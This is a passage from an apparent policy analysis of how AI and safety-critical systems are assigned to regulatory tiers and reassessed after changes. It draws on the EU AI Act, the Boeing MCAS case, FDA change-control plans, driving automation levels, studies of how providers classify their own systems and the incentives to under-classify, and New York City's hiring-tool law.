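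It is also unclear which models are now in the higher tier. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the declaration, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. The declaration and the system card can both be right, because the threshold can depend on the pace of progress across many models. But some duties depend on an individual model. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that "crosses the threshold".

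If the company as a whole has met the threshold but none of its current models has, that duty may not apply to anything yet. Anthropic could avoid the problem by treating every model it uses for research as having met it, or by continuing to invite reviewers when it doesn't have to, as it did with METR. In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Better tests may not resolve such cases soon. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

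## Systems that change tier after they have been assessed

A tier describes a system as it was when someone assessed it. OpenAI moved Astra to a higher tier during development, when the company could still delay the release. Many systems change after people have come to depend on them, so a tier that was correct at first can become wrong.

| What changes | Example | What should trigger a reassessment | Who is likely to notice |
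|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A fault detector that used to sound an alarm now stops the machine | Any increase in what the software can do without approval, or in how far it can go | The engineers who make the change; a regulator only if they report it |
| Use | A writing assistant starts to grade exams | The first use for a purpose in a higher tier | The customer; the provider may see it in usage data |
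| Software | A provider replaces the model behind a product | Each new version, before release | The provider; customers may not be told |
| Continued learning | A hospital model keeps adjusting to new patients | Results outside limits set in advance, or a fixed date | Whoever monitors the results, if anyone does |

Continued learning is the hardest of these to catch because there may be no single event to prompt a review. Suppose a triage model misses 5% of urgent cases in January and its miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. Each monthly change looks small, but after a year the model misses 7.4%. To catch the decline, someone has to compare the model with the version that was assessed, not just with last month's.

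### MCAS: four times the movement, the same classification

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of software that gained authority without moving to a higher class. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS was deterministic, so if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor registered too steep an angle, it moved the stabiliser by an amount engineers had set in a table.

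In 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, Boeing first assessed the danger of it activating by mistake. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing classified this failure in normal flight as "major", which ranks above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Like an integrity level, the class determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. Only the top two classes required a detailed study of which faults could cause the failure.

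The classification depended on how pilots would respond. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column.
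- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by an international team of regulators, found no studies that supported those times, but it did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

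In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds with a limit of 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. The limit at high speeds was almost unchanged, at 0.65 degrees.

The higher limit made the pilot's reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the old limit in about 2.2 seconds, before Boeing expected a pilot to respond. Reaching the new limit took about 9.3 seconds. A pilot who responded in four seconds would stop the movement at 1.1 degrees, already past the old limit, and a slower pilot would face a larger movement.

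Boeing reconsidered the classification but kept the overall rating at major. Its documents recorded that test pilots had tried the low-speed failure in a simulator and rated it minor, and that the high-speed failure was still worse. This conclusion had some basis, because a given movement of the stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

It is unclear how thorough that check was. One part of KNKT's report repeats Boeing's account of the simulator evaluation, but another part concludes that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees. JATR found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment after Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E.

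Boeing's tests omitted three things, whatever the limit. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms the reading would have set off. It did not test repeated activations, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each one. It also did not examine how a single faulty sensor could start the sequence.

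Boeing did rate the failure as hazardous for rare manoeuvres outside normal flight. A hazardous failure could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. But according to JATR, Boeing counted the 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre towards that figure, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as 1 in 10,000. JATR did not think the guidance was meant to be used this way.

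On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes while the pilots dealt with a vibrating control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Near the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, when the certification rules allowed 75 pounds for a short effort with both hands. All 189 people on board died. A similar sequence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157 people on 10 March 2019.

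The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, but KNKT calculated that they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The classification contributed to the crash, because the analyses required for a higher class could have exposed the reliance on one sensor, but KNKT also found failures in maintenance, fault reporting and crew coordination.

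### Who knew that MCAS had changed

Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing the 2016 increase, according to a US Department of Transportation inspector general's report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but the key certification engineers, who were best placed to order a reassessment, did not. The inspector general's later report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), attributed a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limits in the FAA's guidance. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not flagged this one.

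The FAA had also delegated much of the checking. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later passed them to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in that role, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45. JATR believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A Senate Commerce Committee document quotes the FAA as concluding that MCAS no longer relied on a single sensor in the version that returned to service in 2020.

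None of this happened because MCAS was hard to understand. An engineer could see that the new limit was four times the old one. Learned systems also need to be reassessed when their authority grows or when the people supervising them face a harder task. Retraining adds another difficulty, because it can change what a system does without changing any number that a reviewer would recognise as a limit.

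### What counts as a new system under the AI Act

The AI Act deals with later changes partly by making a new party responsible. Under Article 25(1), a company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
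- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists the same three routes after the 2026 amendments. The first requires no technical change, and the third can apply to a company that has never worked on the code.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose, even if the same customer goes on using it. The word "affects" is not clearly limited to changes that make compliance worse. Suppose an update to an exam-marking system cuts the overall error rate from 6% to 4% but raises the rate from 6% to 9% for the tenth of pupils who write in a second language. Although the system is more accurate on average, the provider could hardly argue that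 its compliance is unaffected.

Systems that keep learning would need constant reassessment if every adjustment triggered it. In the text that Osborne Clarke (2026) marked up, Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Stating that the model "will be updated regularly" should not be enough, because the documentation must describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will continue to comply.

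*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, providers have no official examples of how large an unplanned change can be before it requires a new assessment. The Commission's one-third compute rule doesn't help, because it applies to general-purpose models, not finished systems.

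Article 111(2) applies a similar test to older systems, which lose their exemption from the high-risk rules if their design changes significantly. According to the Act's preamble, a significant change in design means much the same as a substantial modification.

The exemption protects companies from having to rebuild products that were lawful when they sold them, but it also gives them a reason not to update those products. If a vendor discovers in 2029 that its 2026 CV screener undervalues applicants with career breaks, retraining the model could bring the whole product into the high-risk tier. Leaving the fault in place would not, although the vendor could still be liable under discrimination law.

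The wording also fits some changes badly. Suppose an employer has used the old screener to advise its recruiters, and in 2028 starts automatically rejecting everyone with a low score. The software now has far more authority over applicants, much as MCAS came to have over the aircraft, but its design hasn't changed. The employer could argue that Article 111(2) still exempts the software. A regulator could reply that changes of purpose also count, because of the preamble's comparison with substantial modification, but the software's purpose has always been to select applicants.

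### An employer turns a chatbot into a CV screener

Suppose a private logistics company starts using a general chatbot to screen applicants in January 2028. A manager gives it a standing instruction to score each CV from 1 to 10 against the job description and send recruiters only those that score at least 7. The chatbot's provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment in its terms, instructions and advertising.

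The chatbot was not high-risk when the company bought it. The company now uses it to evaluate job applicants, a purpose listed in Annex III, and the Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply because the chatbot profiles people. The company has therefore made the chatbot high-risk by changing its purpose, which is the third case in Article 25(1). The company takes on the provider's duties and keeps its own as deployer.

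Because of a paragraph of instructions that took the manager ten minutes to write, the company would have to set up risk management, test the scores for accuracy and bias, write technical documentation, keep logs, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system. As deployer, it must also tell applicants and its workers' representatives about the system.

The original provider is no longer responsible for this use. Article 25(2) normally requires it to cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information. But because the original provider clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system, it doesn't have to hand over its documentation. The new provider must then document the system, possibly without ever seeing its training data or design.

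Small differences in the facts would change who is responsible.

| What happened | Who probably has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider excluded recruitment everywhere | The employer |
| The provider advertised the chatbot for any office task, without limits | The chatbot's provider, under the Commission's draft |
| The employer bought a CV screener and put its own name on it | The employer |
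| The employer retrained a bought CV screener on its own past hires, which the vendor had not planned for | The employer, if the retraining affects compliance |
| The employer began screening with the chatbot in November 2027 and has changed nothing since | Probably nobody, because of Article 111(2) |

In the second row, the employer has not changed the chatbot's purpose, because the European Commission would treat recruitment as part of that purpose from the start.

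It isn't clear how much use it takes to change a system's purpose. A standing instruction that handles every job application is a strong case for saying the purpose has changed. A recruiter who once pastes in a CV and asks whether the candidate seems suitable is a much weaker one, although the effect on that candidate could be the same. The company's legal department is unlikely to hear about a single prompt. An employer that wanted to know would need a rule requiring staff to report new uses, and some way to check the logs.

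The system can change again without the employer doing anything. Suppose the chatbot's provider replaces the underlying model. Given the same instruction, the old model scored 120 of 600 past applicants at 7 or more, while the new one scores 210 of them that high. The employer is legally responsible for a change it didn't make and might not know about. It could protect itself by paying for a fixed version of the model, requiring notice of updates in its contract, and running the same 600 CVs through each new version before using it.

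### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of handling planned changes. The maker of a medical device must normally make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for software that the maker wants to retrain several times a year. A change in the law in December 2022 allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without making a new submission.

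In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers for a description of the specific changes they intend to make, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, both individually and together. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the tests that each version must pass and how the update reaches users.

Suppose a company sells software that flags adult chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. Its plan allows retraining on images from two more makes of scanner. Each new version must find at least 93% of collapsed lungs in a protected set of test images and correctly clear at least 90% of the other images.

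| Proposed change | Within the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on one of the two new scanners; the new version finds 95% and clears 91% | Yes, the company can release it |
| The same retraining, but the new version finds only 91% | No, the company can't release it under the plan |
| Adding a third make of scanner that the plan doesn't mention | No |
| Detecting pneumonia as well | No, this is a new use |
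| Giving a diagnosis without a radiologist | No, the software would have a different role and more authority |

The limits have to be set relative to the version that was originally assessed. If the plan allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the one before, five updates could take the detection rate from 95% to 90% without breaking the rule. The test images also need protection, because a company that keeps adjusting its model to the same images will eventually get good scores that don't carry over to patients.

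Both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's planned changes work only if someone foresees the change. They differ mainly in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to agree that the planned changes are narrow enough.

A numerical limit also leaves less to the maker's judgement. If the FAA had approved MCAS on condition that it moved the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, an increase to 2.5 degrees would have been outside the approval, however severe Boeing thought a failure would be. But a plan covers only the quantities someone thought to limit. A limit on stabiliser movement would not have revealed that MCAS depended on one sensor.

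### Driving automation levels

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation for cars, according to how the driver and the system share the work. Car owners often receive software updates overnight.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road and takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
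| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system watches; the driver must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system, which can reach a safe stop by itself |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | The system |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, and it depends on whether the manufacturer requires the driver to supervise the car constantly, not on how well the car drives. A Level 2 car might handle a busy city well, while a Level 3 car can drive only in slow motorway traffic. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do and the role it gives the driver, so in practice the manufacturer declares it.

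Tesla says its most advanced driver-assistance system is Level 2, but for years it sold the system as "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that this name and "Autopilot", Tesla's name for a simpler system, had misled consumers. By then Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the advanced system's name. It also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the department announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the company's licence to sell cars.

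The name matters because Level 2 is safe only if drivers supervise. In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, finished an investigation of Autopilot and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In more than half of the 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard. Autopilot was correctly declared Level 2 throughout, but many drivers treated it as a higher level.

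Tesla had responded in December 2023 by recalling about two million cars through a software update that added warnings and controls. NHTSA opened a new inquiry the following April into whether this was enough, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse some of the changes. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving, after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found the system defective.

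Updates can also reduce supervision. Tesla has replaced some reminders to hold the steering wheel with a camera that watches the driver's eyes. The car stays at Level 2 because the driver is still responsible. If a later update allowed drivers to read a book on the motorway until the car alerted them to take over, the car would move to Level 3. In California, Tesla would first need a permit that it doesn't need at Level 2. Federal law requires no approval before sale at either level, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

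Europe checks more of these changes before they reach the road. In December 2024, Germany's vehicle authority approved a new version of Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, that raised its top speed to 95 km/h. Mercedes could then offer the update to existing owners. The system stayed at Level 3, but its mistakes would be more dangerous at the higher speed.

Better software can weaken supervision even when nobody changes the level or the rules. Suppose a Level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert driver fails to correct 1 in 100 of them, so that one goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. After several updates, the system makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but drivers have come to trust it so much that they miss half of them. One now goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. The software is a hundred times better, but the car is only twice as safe,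 because the supervision its level depends on now fails half the time. A regulator that looked only at the declared level or the software's error rate would miss this. It would need to measure how quickly drivers respond when the system fails, which is what Boeing had assumed about pilots.

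## Self-classification: errors, disagreement and incentives

Under self-classification, the party that will bear a tier's duties also assigns the tier. Carmakers declare the automation level of their own systems, and the AI Act similarly leaves the choice of tier to the provider. This saves public money, and a provider usually knows its system better than an inspector could. But a provider can misread the law, and even one that reads it correctly may prefer a different tier.

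### What a provider has to put on record

The records a provider must make depend on why it treats its system as outside the high-risk tier. A provider that accepts its system is on the Annex III list but relies on the Article 6(3) filter must document its assessment before the sale, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request (Article 6(4), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

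In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration of these exempted systems. European Union lawmakers kept it in the 2026 amendments, saying it "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they shortened the entry. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires a provider to give its contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the filter condition it relies on, and whether the system is on the market. The amendments removed a short summary of the provider's grounds and a list of the member states where the system was available, both of which appear in the earlier wording in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

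The summary was the more useful of the two. A provider can now state in its entry that a CV tool is exempt because it performs a preparatory task, without explaining why the task is only preparatory. A rejected applicant or a competitor can see the claim but has little to challenge it with. Providers save little, since they must write the full assessment anyway and could have copied a few sentences from it.

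A larger gap concerns providers who never invoke the filter.

| Provider's position | Written assessment of the tier | Entry in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| The program is not AI | Not required | None |
| It is AI, but its use is not on the Annex III list | Not required | None |
| Its use is on the list, but the filter exempts it | Required | Short |
| It is high-risk under Annex III | Part of much fuller documentation | Longer, in most cases |

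The vendor of the CV summariser in the recruitment example could argue that summarising is a preparatory task. It would then have to register, and an authority could find it. If it argued instead that a summary does not evaluate anybody, so the product isn't on the list at all, it would not have to register. The second argument is a stronger claim, but authorities are less likely to notice it. A careful company would keep a written analysis in either case, but the Act requires one only from a company that makes the first argument and so acknowledges that the case is close.

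### Who checks the answer

National market surveillance authorities, which inspect products already on sale, do most of the checking. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* sets out their procedure for exempted systems. An authority that has "sufficient reason" to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a set date. The provider must then correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If the provider misses the date, the authority can fine it and eventually restrict or withdraw the product.

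The guidelines are not binding, but Article 80 requires authorities to use them. A provider that departs from them should therefore expect to lose before the authority, even if it might later win in court.

The amendments move some of the checking from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, which alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or a company in the same group. If a chatbot company builds a recruitment tool on its own model and exempts it, a national authority that doubts the exemption has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

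Under the Article 80 procedure, a provider that misclassified its system in good faith can avoid a fine by correcting the problem on time, but one that did so "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements faces a fine even if it then complies. The distinction is fair, but motive is hard to prove when the law is unclear. A company with a plausible legal memo supporting its classification will seldom appear to have evaded the rules deliberately, even if its managers hoped the lawyers would reach that conclusion.

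The fine may not deter a small company much either. The maximum for large companies is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, but for small companies, and since the amendments for slightly larger ones too, it is the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. A firm with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €150,000. A 2021 study for the Commission, cited in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, estimated the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of 50 people with one high-risk product. An order to withdraw the product would be a much more serious threat than the fine.

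None of this has been tested in practice. Article 80 already applies, but the Annex III rules do not, so authorities have no exemptions to overturn yet. The evidence so far comes from research on how people classify systems when their answers have no consequences.

### How many systems are hard to classify?

*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the research organisation appliedAI, assessed 106 examples of AI in companies while legislators were still negotiating the EU AI Act. The examples came from a public library and covered ten functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. Staff used the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council to ask whether each system was AI, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it and whether it was high-risk.

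They judged 19 systems high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk (42%) and one possibly prohibited. They could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the true high-risk share of the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

The results varied greatly by business function. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, while marketing had almost no doubtful cases. Accounting and finance had the highest share of doubtful cases, about 70%, partly because of anti-fraud software. Banks must by law look for money laundering, and it was unclear whether they do this on behalf of the police, which could make their software a law-enforcement system. It was also unclear whether an AI part still counts as a safety component when a separate safeguard would prevent any harm.

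appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk tier to protect themselves. When it discussed the doubtful cases with EU institutions, however, it heard that most could fall into the lower tier. If both impressions were right, the result would have been over-classification on a large scale, by companies more cautious than the law's own drafters.

People often remember the 40% figure, but it is based on an earlier version of the Act. The final Act changed the list of uses and the filter, and the Commission has since published hundreds of pages of draft examples. The sample was also a collection of illustrations, not a survey of what companies use. The study is therefore better evidence of where the difficulties lie than of how common they are.

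Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) ran a similar exercise in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*. Working with experts in law and computer science, they used the Commission's 2021 draft to classify AI products and projects listed on a German platform. They found that the Act would regulate about 30% of them, and they too reported that it was often unclear how some provisions applied to a particular case.

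### 628 German start-ups

The later appliedAI study used the final Act and a much larger sample. It began with 628 German AI start-ups. A language model with web search read their websites and extracted 2,451 uses of AI, recording details such as purpose, sector and effect on individuals. Five language models from different companies then classified each use. The study adopted the majority label, or the lower tier if there was a tie. Two human reviewers checked the labels and discussed any that either disputed. Each start-up received the tier of its riskiest product.

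| Result | Start-ups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| Could not be classified | 69 | Excluded |

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the high-risk share was well above the 5–15% that the Commission had predicted in 2021. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Commission was estimating a share of AI applications while the study counted companies by their riskiest application. The average start-up had about four. If each application had only a 7% chance of being high-risk, and the chances were independent, the share of start-ups with at least one would be:

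1 − 0.93⁴ = about 25%

So a quarter of start-ups could be high-risk even if the Commission's estimate was right. In reality a company's products resemble one another, so the share of applications that are high-risk is probably above 7%, but it is impossible to tell how far above from the published totals for companies.

The study also left out the Article 6(3) filter because no guidance on it existed at the time. Some of the 142 start-ups may therefore be exempt, particularly those that only sort or format information. A website written to attract customers may also omit a use that would put the product in a higher tier. These two errors have opposite effects on the results, and the data don't show which is larger.

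The 69 excluded start-ups are 11% of the sample, a far smaller share than the 40% of systems that could not be classified in the earlier exercise. The clearer final text of the law may explain part of the improvement. But the studies classified different things by different methods, so the fall from 40% to 11% doesn't measure how much clearer the law became.

Most of the difficult cases depended on facts that a website doesn't give. Software that predicts battery faults could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product or a power network, and unregulated if it only helps an owner decide when to buy a new battery. A shift planner that uses expected customer numbers is probably low-risk, while one that uses employees' personal characteristics could easily be high-risk. The providers would know some of these facts, but they might not know them for a product they sell into many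 sectors.

### Difficulty is not the same as error

People who build a product know more about it than an outsider reading a website. Schnitzer and colleagues studied these insiders at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire with definitions, examples and links to the law. Eleven employees first used it on real projects, including software to detect fights on trains and a system to control heating in buildings, while at least two researchers watched. Another 67 then used an improved version on their own, and the software recorded which help items they opened.

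Twenty-one of the 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other product laws, which asks whether a law in Annex I covers the system and requires an outside assessment. An engineer may need specialist knowledge of the detailed scope of the machinery, lift or medical-device rules to answer it. This result fits the problems with safety components described earlier.

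In the sessions with observers, several participants answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone could abuse their system, when the question was about the system's purpose. An engineer who knows the Machinery Regulation can make a similar mistake by applying its definition of a safety component to the AI Act, where the term means something else. These mistakes can go unnoticed because people who think they have understood a question may not report any difficulty.

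Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but did not compare the 67 answers with a correct classification, so the figure of 21 out of 67 is not an error rate. Someone who found every question easy may still have chosen the wrong tier. The users also came from a single industrial group and worked with a tool that two legal experts had checked. A ten-person software firm reading the Act by itself would probably do worse.

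Only half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up question felt confident about using the tool without support. The larger group rated the chance to ask an expert above every other form of help, but only six people out of 67 clicked on the expert's contact details. Definitions and examples were much more popular. If this pattern holds elsewhere, better examples in the Commission's guidelines would reach more people than a helpline.

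In one experiment that tested accuracy, *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues asked people to classify cases under a draft of the Act, with and without a decision tree that led them through a series of simple questions. The tree considerably improved the accuracy of people without legal training and cut the time they needed. This is good evidence that part of the error comes from the way the law is arranged. But the researchers could mark the answers to these cases right or wrong, whereas experts may not agree on how to classify the systems that cause the most trouble in practice.

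### Would two experts choose the same tier?

No published study appears to report how often independent experts agree when they classify the same systems under the final Act. This is a serious gap because, if a system's tier depends on who classifies it, companies cannot easily predict which rules will apply and the public is protected unevenly.

The start-up study comes closest. The five models' vote matched the final human label in 89.6% of cases, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe calls the tool's accuracy. But the reviewers saw the models' label before deciding, and people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown. Two reviewers who had not seen the label might have matched the models less often.

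The disagreements are informative all the same. The reviewers changed the label of 58 start-ups and moved 57 of them to a lower tier. The models had placed 197 start-ups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers kept only 142 there. A company that relied on such a tool without review would often take on duties it didn't owe. (All five models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

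The reviewers never raised a start-up into the high-risk tier. Either the models missed no high-risk start-ups, which is possible for models this cautious, or the reviewers looked less closely at products already labelled safe. Showing reviewers a random sample of products with the labels hidden could distinguish these explanations.

A proper study of agreement would also have to account for chance. Suppose two people each call a quarter of systems high-risk at random. They would agree on 62.5% of all systems, because both would say "high-risk" 6.25% of the time and "not high-risk" 56.25% of the time. An agreement rate of 70% would therefore be poor. Researchers normally report a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but the start-up study gives none for its two reviewers.

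Disagreement between authorities could matter more than disagreement between companies. The European Commission says its draft guidelines are meant to support uniform application of the rules, but authorities in 27 member states will apply them. If one authority accepts a summariser as preparatory and another doesn't, the stricter reading may lead to an order that covers the provider's sales across the whole EU.

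### The jump in cost at a cut-off

Honest confusion should lead to systems being placed in tiers that are too high as well as too low, but incentives mostly favour the lower tier. The strength of those incentives depends on how abruptly compliance costs rise between tiers.

Suppose a law applied a set of duties costing €400,000 a year to any provider with more than 100 business customers, and each customer beyond the hundredth brought in €20,000 of profit. The duties would cost as much as 20 customers earn:

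€400,000 ÷ €20,000 = 20

| Customers the provider could have | Profit above the cut-off | Result of growing, after the duties |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | €100,000 | €300,000 worse than stopping at 100 |
| 112 | €240,000 | €160,000 worse |
| 120 | €400,000 | No difference |
| 135 | €700,000 | €300,000 better |

A provider that would exceed the cut-off by fewer than 20 customers gains by not exceeding it. If every provider followed this reasoning, many would cluster at exactly 100 customers, which economists call bunching, and almost none would have between 101 and 119. A smaller jump in cost would shrink this gap. Duties costing €100,000, for example, would deter only providers within five customers of the cut-off.

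Self-classification also lets a provider have 112 customers and report 100. It then keeps the extra €240,000 and avoids the duties. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed €2.4 million before the provider does better by stopping at 100 customers. Regulators can raise the chance of discovery or the penalty, but a provider that thinks nobody will check has little reason to care about the penalty.

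Many French labour rules, such as the duty to set up a works council, started to apply when a firm reached 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found that an unusually large number of French firms had just under 50 employees between 1995 and 2007, with a sharp drop at the cut-off. They estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour.

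Some of the clustering of firms just below the cut-off may have reflected under-reporting rather than actual firm size. *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille des entreprises françaises* (Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, 2010) found that the drop in the number of firms at the cut-off was much smaller in payroll records than in the figures firms gave in their tax returns. Firms that stop hiring and firms that under-report their staff look the same in a single set of self-reported figures, so a second source is needed to distinguish them.

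No study appears to have tested for bunching around a cut-off for AI. Compute thresholds are the obvious place to look because they are numerical, but few developers train models near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, many do not publish their figures, and the estimates are imprecise. The French researchers could see a pattern because they had data on many thousands of firms. With a few dozen models, a cluster below a threshold could easily be chance. Anthropic has admitted that costly safeguards gave it a reason not to declare that a capability threshold had been met, which is evidence of the incentive but not of how often companies act on it.

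### Incentives when the cut-off is a description

Annex III has no scale on which systems could bunch, but compliance costs also jump when a system is classified as high-risk. Suppose an office assistant has a feature that ranks job applicants and earns €250,000 a year. If the high-risk duties cost €400,000, the provider has a reason to avoid them. It could remove the feature, which would eliminate both the risk and the duties. It could make the feature display qualifications without ranking anybody, which would reduce the risk and might bring the product under the filter. Or it could leave the software unchanged and describe it as a tool for "organising candidate information".

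A count of high-risk systems would fall by one in all three cases, although the law succeeds only in the first two, so the EU's database will be hard to interpret. A low number of high-risk entries could mean that most AI is harmless, that providers have made their products safer, or that they have become better at writing descriptions. To find out which, an authority would have to sample exempted products and examine what they do.

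Small firms have the strongest reason to keep compliance costs down. Median funding in each tier of the start-up study was about €1.4 million to €2.4 million. The 2021 estimate of first-year compliance costs is 9% to 22% of that, although many start-ups have fewer than 50 staff and might pay less. Investors were not avoiding high-risk start-ups when the institute collected its funding data in July 2024. Those start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. But the Act had not yet entered into force, so this is weak evidence about what investors will do once companies have to pay.

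Caution works against these incentives. A large, well-known company may put a doubtful product in the higher tier because a scandal would cost far more than the paperwork, which its customers may require anyway. Large companies could therefore over-classify while small ones under-classify, and an average for the whole market would hide both.

### New York's hiring law

New York City has a law whose scope depends heavily on the judgement of those it regulates. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using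 the tool.

All of this applies only if the tool "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer can easily get below this cut-off. If it gives a computer score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, it is covered. If it changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the work sample, it is not covered, although most candidates would finish in nearly the same order. An employer with no formal weights has to decide whether its recruiters in practice rely on the score most, and nobody outside the company can see how they work.

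For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

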